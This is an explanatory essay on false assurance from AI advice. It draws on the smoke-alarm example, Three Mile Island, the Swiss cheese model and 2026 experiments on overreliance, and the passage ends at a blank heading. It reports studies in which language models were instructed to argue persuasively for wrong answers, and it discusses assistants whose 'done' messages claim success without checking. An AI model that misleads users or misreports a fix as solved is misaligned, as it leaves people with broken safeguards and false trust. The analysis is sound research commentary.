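# False assurance from AI advice that appears to solve a problem

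## What false assurance is and why it stays hidden

False assurance is confidence that a problem is solved, which looks justified but is wrong. With AI advice, it can arise when someone follows an assistant's answer and the trouble stops, or a message reports that the job is done, but the underlying fault remains. Most of the ideas for thinking about this kind of mistake come from engineers who look after aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, and who worried about it long before chatbots existed. *It Ain't What You Know…* (2026), a process safety note from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), treats false certainty as no less hazardous than ignorance. According to the note, a confident belief may never have been true, may be incomplete, or may have stopped being true because something changed. Similarly, some fixes never worked, some cover only part of the problem, and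 some work until the next update.

The root cause of a problem is the fault that produces the symptom and that a real fix must remove. Apparent resolution means the signs of a solved problem, such as a vanished symptom, a passed test or a statement that the work is finished. These signs can appear whether or not the problem is gone. A false fix is a change that produces apparent resolution but leaves the problem in place.

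### Four ways a fix can turn out

Suppose a smoke alarm starts chirping at two in the morning because its battery is low. The owner asks an AI assistant how to make it stop. The assistant says to open the cover, take out the battery, hold down the test button for a few seconds to drain any leftover charge, and close the cover. The owner does this, the chirping stops, and the household goes back to sleep with an alarm that no longer works.

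The advice accurately answered the question asked. But the chirp was a symptom of a worn battery in a device that protects people from fire, and taking the battery out removed the protection along with the chirp. Nothing in the hallway reveals the mistake afterwards, because a working smoke alarm is also silent almost every night.

The same alarm can illustrate all four combinations of how things are and how they look:

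| | The problem appears solved | The problem appears unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **The problem is solved** | Working fix. The owner fits a new battery and the chirping stops. The search ends, and should. | False alarm. The owner fits a new battery, but the device chirps on until someone resets it. Some effort goes to waste. |
| **The problem is unsolved** | False fix. The owner removes the battery and the chirping stops. The search ends with the alarm dead. | Visible failure. The owner blows the dust out of the device and the chirping goes on. The owner tries something else. |

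False assurance is the confidence that usually comes with a false fix. An owner who knows that the silent alarm in the hallway is dead, and plans to buy a battery in the morning, has a false fix without false assurance.

Most answers that people call wrong fail visibly. The user loses time and some patience, then tries again. After a false fix, the user stops trying because the problem appears to be solved. Suppose that each piece of advice leads to a real fix with probability *r*, a false fix with probability *f* and a visible failure with probability *v*, where the three add up to 1, and that the user tries again after every visible failure. The chance that the search ends in a false fix is *f* + *vf* + *v*²*f* + …, which equals *f* / (*r* + *f*). Visible failures therefore make the search longer but don't affect the odds of where it ends.

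In an invented example, one adviser gives a real fix 50% of the time, a false fix 5% and a visible failure 45%. If users keep trying until a fix appears to work, about 9% of their searches end in a false fix. A second adviser gives a real fix 70% of the time, a false fix 20% and a visible failure 10%. It looks better by the usual standard because it is right more often on the first try and needs fewer tries, but about 22% of searches with it end in a false fix. These figures assume that attempts are alike and that a visible failure does no lasting harm, which is false of a gas leak or a deleted database. Where these assumptions roughly hold, someone choosing between two sources of advice should care more about how often each is wrong without showing it than about how often each is wrong overall.

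A false fix also distorts the feedback people need to calibrate their trust in an adviser. The owner of the alarm remembers that the assistant helped, so they trust its next answer more than they should. If there is a fire eight months later, people are unlikely to connect the silent alarm with the earlier chat. Similarly, a software patch can suppress a crash without fixing the bug.

### Active failures, latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

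The psychologist James Reason supplied the standard vocabulary for problems that stay hidden before they cause harm. In *Human error*, a short article for doctors, Reason (2000) divides the weaknesses in a system's defences by where they come from. Active failures are unsafe acts (slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure) by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine. Their effect is direct and usually short-lived. Reason's example is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another, creating the conditions for the explosion.

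Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. Some, such as understaffing and fatigue, make errors more likely. Others leave long-lasting holes in the defences, and Reason lists "untrustworthy alarms and indicators" among these. Reason first called latent conditions latent *errors*. He changed the word on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a sensible decision can also create a weakness, according to *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's (2020) history of the model.

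The exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but people who look for latent conditions can find and repair them before anything goes wrong.

The Swiss cheese model combines the two. A hazardous system has several layers of defence, including alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and written procedures. Each layer is like a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

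Suppose a system has three defences that each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, so all three fail together one time in a thousand. If a false fix has left one of them broken for months, all three are down one time in a hundred. The risk is ten times higher, but everyone who relies on the system still believes it has three working defences.

A false fix has features of both of Reason's categories. The person who takes out the smoke alarm's battery is in direct contact with the device, as in an active failure. But the result is a latent condition, a lasting gap in protection that nobody notices until there is a fire. Reason mostly attributes latent conditions to designers and managers. Someone who repairs a device on advice is also briefly acting as its designer, usually without thinking of it that way.

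The model has well-known critics. Nancy Leveson, who analyses accidents as failures of control, regards it as a reinvention of H. W. Heinrich's 1931 domino model, which pictured an injury as the last of five falling dominoes, the first being a person's ancestry and social environment. Erik Hollnagel is milder and calls the model "complex linear" because it adds up latent conditions and unsafe acts along a line, whereas a systemic model would let causes and effects act on each other. Sidney Dekker objects that a picture of separate layers encourages people to inspect the parts and neglect the whole. Several authors, as Larouzee and Le Coze show, also complain that the picture gives investigators no guidance on what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace.

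In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) answers the comparison with dominoes well by pointing out that each falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next. In Reason's model, the failure of one barrier does not bring down the next, which is expected to hold. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient alone. This is a real logical difference, although *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still classifies both models as chains of events.

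Hopkins is less convincing on independence. Leveson objects that the model assumes independent barriers, and Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent but says this is no fault of the model. That may be so, but it is a hazard for anyone who uses the model to count defences. The one-in-a-thousand figure above holds only if no single cause can open holes in all three slices at once, and a check with the same blind spot as the thing it checks adds much less protection than an independent one. The same passage of Hopkins is more relevant to false assurance where it attributes major accidents to the absence of barriers that were supposed to be in place, rather than to wildly improbable events.

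Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason's admission that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and that he never meant it as a scientific model of that kind. They defend it as a picture that people with different training can share, but how far people do share it is uncertain. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Thomas Perneger, 2005) reports a survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer. So the model is useful for asking where a defence may be missing, but not for estimating how likely that is.

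### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island prompted a series of conferences on human error, and Wreathall and Reason met at one of them in 1981. The accident remains one of the clearest cases of people acting on a reassuring sign.

At the Pennsylvania plant, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped at 36 seconds past four in the morning on March 28, 1979. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened, as designed, to let off some of the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and fission stopped. The reactor still needed cooling because radioactive decay continued to produce about 6% as much heat as before.

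Three emergency pumps started up to supply the steam generators with water, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. But no water was getting through, because a valve was closed on each of the two emergency lines. Two lights on the panel showed this, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. After eight minutes a second operator, Craig Faust, found the closed valves and opened them. Staff had closed the valves for a routine test two days before and may never have reopened them. Investigators could not rule out that someone closed them later by mistake, either from the control room in the first minutes of the accident or from elsewhere in the plant. The eight-minute delay made no significant difference to the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

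The relief valve mattered far more. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen far enough, but it stuck open. A light on the panel indicated that the electric power that had opened the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of what the system could hold, escaped through the valve and a drain line.

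The operators' next actions made sense if the valve was closed. They judged how much water the reactor's cooling system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it, and that level was rising. At first it rose because the operators had turned on a pump that added water faster than the stuck valve let it out. Later it rose because steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the tank, even though the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system. So when two large pumps came on automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, the operator Edward Frederick let them run for about two and a half minutes, then shut one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

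The operators kept receiving contrary evidence. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings of about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, the pipe usually ran hot, and Zewe thought the rest of the heat was left over from when the relief valve had opened properly. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building. Frederick, who did not know where the water came from, recommended turning off the sump pumps to avoid moving possibly radioactive water out of the building.

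Shortly after six, the reactor manufacturer's representative at the site, on a telephone call with managers, asked whether anyone had shut the block valve, a backup that could stop the flow if the relief valve stuck open. Someone went to find out, and the operators closed it at 6:22. It is unclear whether the question prompted them, since Frederick also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. By then the water had fallen below the top of the core. Before the morning was over, as much as two-thirds of the core was uncovered, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. If the crew had realised early on that the relief valve was open and had shut the block valve, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the company.

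Three signs in that control room suggested that things were in order:

| Sign | What it tracked | What it suggested | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief-valve light | Whether the power that opened the valve was on | The valve had shut | The valve was stuck open |
| Emergency feedwater pumps running | The pumps | The steam generators had water | Closed valves blocked both lines |
| High level in the pressurizer | The water level in one tank | The system had plenty of water | The reactor was losing water |

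All three indications were accurate. The light and the running pumps were evidence that an action had been taken, since the power had gone off and the pumps had started. The operators needed evidence that the state had changed, with the valve shut and water reaching the steam generators. The two kinds of evidence agree as long as the machinery works, so people get used to reading one as the other and are misled when a valve sticks. Measuring a state is not always enough either, because the measurement can be taken in the wrong place, as the pressurizer level was.

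In Reason's terms, the light and the leak were both latent conditions. The light had misled nobody until the valve stuck. Because of the leak, the crew had come to expect a hot pipe. Cutting the flow of water was an active failure, and it followed from what the operators believed.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for cases where safety activities provide unwarranted assurance of safety. In law, evidence is probative if it tends to prove something. Rae and Alexander find probative blindness in historical accidents and in everyday safety work, and they distinguish it from other phenomena so that people can examine the probative value of their current activities.

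The word "unwarranted" distinguishes probative blindness from simple error. A technician who misreads a gauge has made an error, and a second look will correct it. In probative blindness, everyone may follow the procedure exactly, but the activity could not have revealed the danger, or nobody would have acted on it if it had. The system need not be unsafe. Someone who checks a smoke alarm by listening for silence is probatively blind even if the alarm works, because a dead alarm would be silent too. Their confidence is correct only by luck. False assurance is the case where the confidence is both unwarranted and wrong.

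The safety engineer John McDermid gave a lecture on false assurance some years before Rae and Alexander's paper. Bishop (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, sums up the lecture's theme as people ignoring contrary evidence or not seeking it. These are two different causes of false assurance. The crew at Three Mile Island saw contrary evidence and explained it away, one reading at a time. The owner of the smoke alarm has no contrary evidence because getting any would require pressing a button.

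A whole organisation can fall into the same state. In safety-critical industries, a developer often has to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft before it lost one of the planes over Afghanistan in 2006. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes the independent review of the loss, which found that drawing up the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". Such a safety case may be worse than none, because people can at least see when one is missing.

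This worry now extends to AI, since some developers have included safety cases in their plans for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how such a case would work, acknowledges the criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are so hard to write well or to review. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more critical in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a conclusion, and they object to arguments that a model is safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. They note that an aeroplane is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. They grant that the AI work they criticise includes rigorous testing, but they object to what people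 conclude when a test finds nothing.

*Ethical Assurance* cites a finding by Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli that there is no conclusive evidence that safety assurance works, partly because industries practice it so differently that nobody can tell which parts reduce the risk. Safety science has described false assurance well but has not shown by experiment which remedy is best.

### What carries over to AI advice

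Extending this idea from reactors and aircraft to AI advice is an inference. Reason wrote about hospitals and industrial plants, and the work on safety cases for frontier AI concerns the safety of the models themselves, not whether a user's boiler still leaks after they follow a model's advice.

The distinction between action and state carries over best, because it depends on what a sign is connected to and not on anything specific to nuclear power. An assistant in a chat window cannot detect the chirping in the hallway, so its promise that the chirping will stop is a prediction. If the user then types that it has stopped and the assistant replies that the problem is solved, the reply adds no information to what the user supplied. When an assistant can make the change itself, by editing a file or altering a setting, its closing message is closer to the relief-valve light. The message is at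 best evidence that the edit went through, and it is not evidence that the edit fixed the fault unless something has examined the result.

The way people ask for help probably makes the problem worse. A user notices a symptom and asks how to stop it, and taking out the battery fully answers that request. A good electrician would ask what the chirp was for. An assistant may ask too, but if it doesn't, a user who doesn't know to ask that question can't tell that anything is missing.

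Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The operators at Three Mile Island faced about a hundred alarms within minutes and could not go and look at the valve. Most people with AI advice have time, and the smoke alarm has a test button, so they can check more easily than the crew could. Many false fixes at home are also harmless or show themselves within a day, as when a tap starts dripping again. But a reactor has several layers of defence, while a house may have only one smoke alarm. Investigators also go through the logs and interview the crew when a power station fails. Nobody investigates a home smoke alarm this way, so a false fix can last as long as the house without being counted as a failure.

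## Why people accept the answer and stop checking

People who follow an assistant's advice often have an easy way to check it, such as pressing the test button on a smoke alarm. Several experiments from 2026 measured how readily people accept a wrong answer from an AI and what makes them check it.

Overreliance means accepting or acting on AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. A person's reliance is well calibrated if they follow a good adviser often and a bad one rarely. This requires learning how often the adviser is right, and for that they need ground truth, which means facts established by something other than the advice.

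### Trust starts high, and feedback brings it down

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who were given the correct answers with people who weren't. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation was the test, in which the model always disagreed with the participant.

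The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative because it randomly assigned who saw the correct answer after each round. For the final test, the experimenters picked a question that the participant had answered correctly and was very sure about (95% confident on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, 67% gave up their own right answer if the model had been helpful so far, compared with 21% if it had been unhelpful (wrong four times in a row). Among those without that feedback, 38% gave up their answer with the helpful model and 48% with the unhelpful one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

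People were easier to persuade when they were initially unsure of their answer. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback, and in the last round they followed the helpful model's advice 95% of the time and the unhelpful model's 61% of the time. In the second, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

These percentages don't estimate how often people follow an ordinary assistant's mistakes, because the model was instructed to persuade and allowed to lie, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. But the random assignment in the third experiment gives good evidence for the effect of feedback itself.

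People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. They resisted many bad arguments but didn't trust the model less on the next question. Noticing that an answer looks odd seems to be a separate step from trusting its source less, and people rarely lowered their trust without confirmation that the answer was wrong.

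Trust in the model was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to build as the model proved itself. In the fourth experiment, which used a newer model and somewhat older adults, people changed their answers in 83% of first-round disagreements with the AI, compared with 50% of those with human advisers. The human advisers were other participants who often knew little about the position they had to defend, so the comparison doesn't show how people weigh an AI against an expert.

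Knowledge protected people from falsehoods only when they were sure of it. Across all four experiments, when people were 50% confident in their own answer, the model was about as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they are likely to lack the protection that confident knowledge gives.

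### An available answer replaces "I don't know"

People who know they don't have the answer have a reason to open the manual or call an electrician. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined what happens to that doubt when an AI is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The experimenters chose details that online text rarely mentions, so their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all the questions wrong.

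In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The 812 people in the second study also rated their confidence. When they were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. In the last study, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as now happens in search engines. The share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%, and the share of correct answers from 27% to 7%.

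The people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned a correct answer, or one they could have reached by themselves. If the AI had only led people to replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer, the number of correct answers would not have fallen.

The experimenters deliberately chose questions the AI would get wrong. When an adviser is usually right, following it is sensible, so an experimenter can't tell good judgement from blind trust. Making the AI fail removes that ambiguity, but participants weren't told that the situation was unusual, and someone who had found assistants reliable about films had a decent reason to believe this one. The experimenters also tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, which often got the other questions right but all failed the hardest one. The results therefore describe what people do when the AI is wrong, not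 how often it is wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct. If they do, most of that decline would be harmless.

### Cognitive surrender, and when deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result.

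Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

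In Study 1, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. People with the assistant opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The assistant also raised people's overall confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong, and people who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

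The 80% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have made the planted error on their own. The change in accuracy is a fairer measure. People solved 46% of the puzzles without AI, 71% when the AI had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. A drop of 14 points is serious, but much smaller than the 80% figure suggests. The data also don't fully justify the label "surrender", because the experiments recorded only answers. Someone who examined the AI's reasoning carefully and found it convincing was counted the same as someone who copied it.

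Deferring to the assistant was not a bad policy in this experiment, even though the experimenters had sabotaged half of its answers. Averaged over the two kinds of puzzle, accuracy was about 51% with the assistant and 46% without it. If people had kept using it in the same way, it would have improved their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. These puzzles are hard, and the threshold would be higher for tasks that people do well by themselves. Still, a person who relies on a usually correct adviser without checking each answer is often behaving reasonably.

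Whether to check depends on more than the adviser's accuracy. A check is worth making when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the effort it takes. That expected harm is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the check would reveal the error, times the harm from not finding out. Suppose an assistant's fixes for dripping taps fail unnoticed one time in fifty, and each failure wastes an hour later on. Even a perfect check would then save the user just over a minute on average. Pressing the button on a smoke alarm takes a few seconds, and people can die if the alarm doesn't work, so the check is worth making even if the assistant is almost always right.

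People in these experiments could not tell the good answers from the bad ones. In Study 3, where Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Deferring to the AI can be the best policy on average and still produce false assurance when the AI is wrong, because its wrong answers feel the same as its right ones.

### Who looks things up

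Most of these participants had little chance to verify anything. Jones and colleagues told people not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked elsewhere. In ordinary life people can easily use a search engine, so these designs could exaggerate the problem.

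In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) removed this restriction. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could use any website or other chatbot, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

Most people either opened ordinary web pages for all six questions (82 people) or did so for none (63 people). Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to consult other sources, and people who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot were more likely to open an ordinary web page. Those with high trust tended to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes. However, the survey measured trust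 after the task, so what happened during the task may have affected their answers. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the tracking extension, so those who stayed may be unusual.

Looking things up did not reliably help either. People who visited more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate. People who consulted other AI sources did better overall, but a given person did no better on the questions where they consulted more of them, so the difference may come from the kind of person who consults them. There were many misleading sources on the questions, and one question (when did a country first recognise internet access as a basic human right?) had a debatable answer. Many participants said that they looked for agreement between sources. But they saw the chatbot's answer first, and the experimenters suspect that people often settled for a single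 page that matched it.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. Half of the participants got the same information in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high in the warm version, though the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase to nearly four times the odds. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking or overall accuracy.

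Other evidence on friendliness is mixed. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, models that flattered the participant early on were more likely to win, but the flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the wins. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of human-like AI, reports that people who credit an AI with feelings are, if anything, slightly less inclined to take its advice. It also notes that Shaw and Nave never tested whether human-like cues cause cognitive surrender. A cheerful tone may make a wrong answer easier to accept, but the evidence for this is still weak.

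An official logo might also discourage checking. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence on assistants that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's help tool. They found few direct studies of these assistants and drew mostly on related research, including work on product search and medical questions. They separate three things that researchers often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A person can be sceptical and never check, or check and miss the error. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Much of what researchers say about why people don't check is therefore a guess based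 on people's final decisions.

According to the review, general warnings are easy to add but do little to make people check. In one randomised trial, medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice as often as students who didn't. Jones and colleagues had also told their participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, and in one experiment it helped people detect errors on three tasks. Links to sources also seem to help, probably because they make checking easier.

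An organisation can undo its own warning by advertising its assistant as reliable. A 2024 case cited by Blanchard and colleagues suggests that a disclaimer doesn't remove the organisation's responsibility either. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Anyone who signs off work based on an assistant's answer should assume that a warning label didn't make users check the answer or shift the blame.

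### What payment and feedback change

If people skip checks because nothing depends on the answer, paying them for accuracy should make them check more. Three of the five studies by Marcoccia and colleagues included groups that gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents for each right answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told people immediately whether they were right. Jones and colleagues gave feedback without payment.

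| Experiment | What changed for participants | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI on request | Payment | Said "I don't know" | 2% | 8% |
| | | Answered correctly | 11% | 16% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, AI answer always shown | Payment | Said "I don't know" | 1% | 7% |
| | | Answered correctly | 7% | 14% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Payment and feedback | Rejected the AI's wrong answer after asking for it | 20% | 42% |
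| Jones and colleagues, model wrong so far | Feedback | Gave up a right answer | 48% | 21% |
| Jones and colleagues, model right so far | Feedback | Gave up a right answer | 38% | 67% |

Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but those with AI still declined far fewer questions than those without it. When the AI was available on request, people paid for accuracy declined 8% of the questions, while people without AI under the same payment rule declined 41%. With 16% of answers right and 76% wrong, the average participant with AI stood to lose about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for a participant without it. The base fee was 30 pence. Payment also made people consult the AI less often, about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and override it more. The experimenters had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know", but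 they did not find this in any of the three studies.

In the experiment by Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback together doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, but people still followed it 58% of the time. Since every participant in that group got both, their separate effects are unknown. Time pressure, tested separately with a 30-second limit, lowered accuracy overall but did not clearly make people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

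Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but the last row of the table shows that it left them more exposed to an error from an adviser with a good one. After four confirmed successes, two-thirds of people gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned the adviser's record accurately, but this did not help them judge the argument they were given.

All of these stakes were small. A person whose house might burn down has a much stronger motive to be careful than one who might lose ten cents. But that motive can only lead someone to check while they still think the problem might not be solved, and a person who believes the alarm is fixed has no reason to think about it.

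### A false signal of success

The experimenters showed the correct answer on a screen. After a repair, nobody tells the user whether it worked, so the user naturally treats the end of the chirping as proof that it did. If the chirping stopped because the battery is out, the silence is a false sign of success, which is a case of probative blindness.

This suggests that a false fix could be worse for calibration than no feedback. People without feedback keep the trust they started with, while people who see the symptom disappear each time have what looks like confirmation that the advice was right. If they respond to this as the participants did to a screen that showed the model had been right each time, a run of false fixes should push their trust towards the level in the 67% group.

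This last step is an inference, because the experiments tested answers to questions, not repairs, and none gave participants false feedback. The effect could be weaker for repairs, since a leak may come back the next day and people may be warier about wiring than about film trivia. It could also be stronger, since participants in Jones and colleagues' final test began with a rival answer of their own, while someone who asks how to silence an alarm usually has none.

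If *r* is again the chance of a real fix and *f* the chance of a false one, a user who counts every apparent fix as a success will see a success rate of *r* + *f*, which is too high by *f*. If the user later discovers a share *d* of the false fixes and connects them with the advice, the apparent rate falls to *r* + (1 − *d*)*f*. The second invented adviser from the previous section, with 70% real fixes and 20% false ones, would seem to succeed 90% of the time if the user discovered none of the false fixes, and 80% if the user discovered half of them. More experience doesn't correct the error, and a user with a hundred such results will be more confident in the 90% figure than a user with ten.

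## Before acting: what would count as solved, and does the advice fit

The best time to decide what would count as solved is before asking the assistant. The written standard can be brief, but it needs an observation that would show the problem is solved, one that would show it isn't, and the time when someone could make each observation.

| Problem | Shows it is solved | Shows it is not | When |
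|---|---|---|---|
| A smoke alarm chirps | The alarm sounds when the owner presses the test button | The button does nothing, or the chirping comes back | The button at once, the chirping over the next week |
| A pipe leaks under the sink | A paper towel under the joint is dry after an evening of normal use | The towel is damp | The next morning |
| An ex-partner knows where someone goes | Someone has found how the ex gets the information and closed that route | The ex knows about a trip that took place after the fix | Whenever the ex lets it slip, which may be never |

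Taking the battery out of the smoke alarm fails this standard within seconds. Writing the standard first also tends to improve the question, because an owner who has written "the alarm sounds" is more likely to ask how to get it working than how to make it stop. Some results can't be usefully observed for a long time, such as whether a new diet has prevented a heart attack. The standard should then give the earliest date when evidence could exist, and the problem stays open until that date.

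Someone who decides what counts as solved only after acting on the advice will probably set the standard too low, because by then the most noticeable thing is whatever the advice changed. For example, a chirping alarm in the hallway goes quiet, as the assistant predicted. The owner wants to go back to bed and, without deciding to lower the standard, settles for an alarm that has stopped chirping instead of one that works.

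Researchers guard against the same drift. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on medical questions in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They fixed the questions, the scoring rules and a reference standard for each answer before any chatbot replied, and changed none of them later. Each standard listed the errors that could plausibly harm a patient and, where several answers were acceptable, the full range of them. A household standard can do both. If it turns out to be wrong, for example because the owner learns that this alarm chirps when the whole unit is too old, the owner should change it and note why before looking at the next result.

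### Correct in general, wrong for the situation

Even with a good standard for what counts as solved, users can only use it to identify bad advice after someone has followed that advice. But some advice could never meet the standard, and the user can often work this out beforehand. NYU's *When AI gives advice, correct is not enough*, a web page about two studies led by researchers at the university, suggests asking "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?"

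In the first study, *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) rated GPT-4's answers to 900 security questions of the kind ordinary users ask, about topics such as passwords, scams, antivirus software and home networks. They took most of the questions from the help pages of government agencies, banks, security companies and other organisations with a stake in users' safety. For each question, the raters agreed on authoritative sources and compared the answer with them. They scored accuracy, thoroughness and relevance on three-point scales, and recorded whether the answer began by addressing the question. Four raters first scored the same 72 answers and agreed substantially, then divided the rest with a fifth rater.

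GPT-4's answers were fully accurate 73% of the time, thorough 68%, relevant 98% and direct 83%. Only 415 of the 900 answers met all four criteria. Of the other 485, 63 failed only because they were slow to get to the point, which leaves about 47% of all answers with some fault of content. Raters put 26% of answers in the middle category for accuracy and 1% in the lowest, so very few were simply wrong, but one bad step in a mostly correct answer is harder to spot than nonsense.

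Answers to how-to questions were the worst, with 69% accurate and 57% thorough. Of the answers about a particular product or company, 44% had no faults in their content, compared with 60% of answers to other questions.

The most common content error was a wrong or incomplete set of on-screen steps, which the raters recorded 169 times across GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini. Users would notice many of these errors, for example when they couldn't find a menu. Other errors were rarer but more likely to produce false assurance. Fifteen answers treated HTTPS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, as a sign that a website is trustworthy, although phishing sites use it too. Nineteen oversold a security product. When someone asked what to do after a thief got the master password to their password manager, the models left out revoking the thief's access and changing the passwords stored inside.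 The user would change the master password and see the manager working normally, but the thief would still have the passwords to the user's other accounts.

These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. The kinds of error are more useful as a list of things to look for.

### Advice for people facing an abuser

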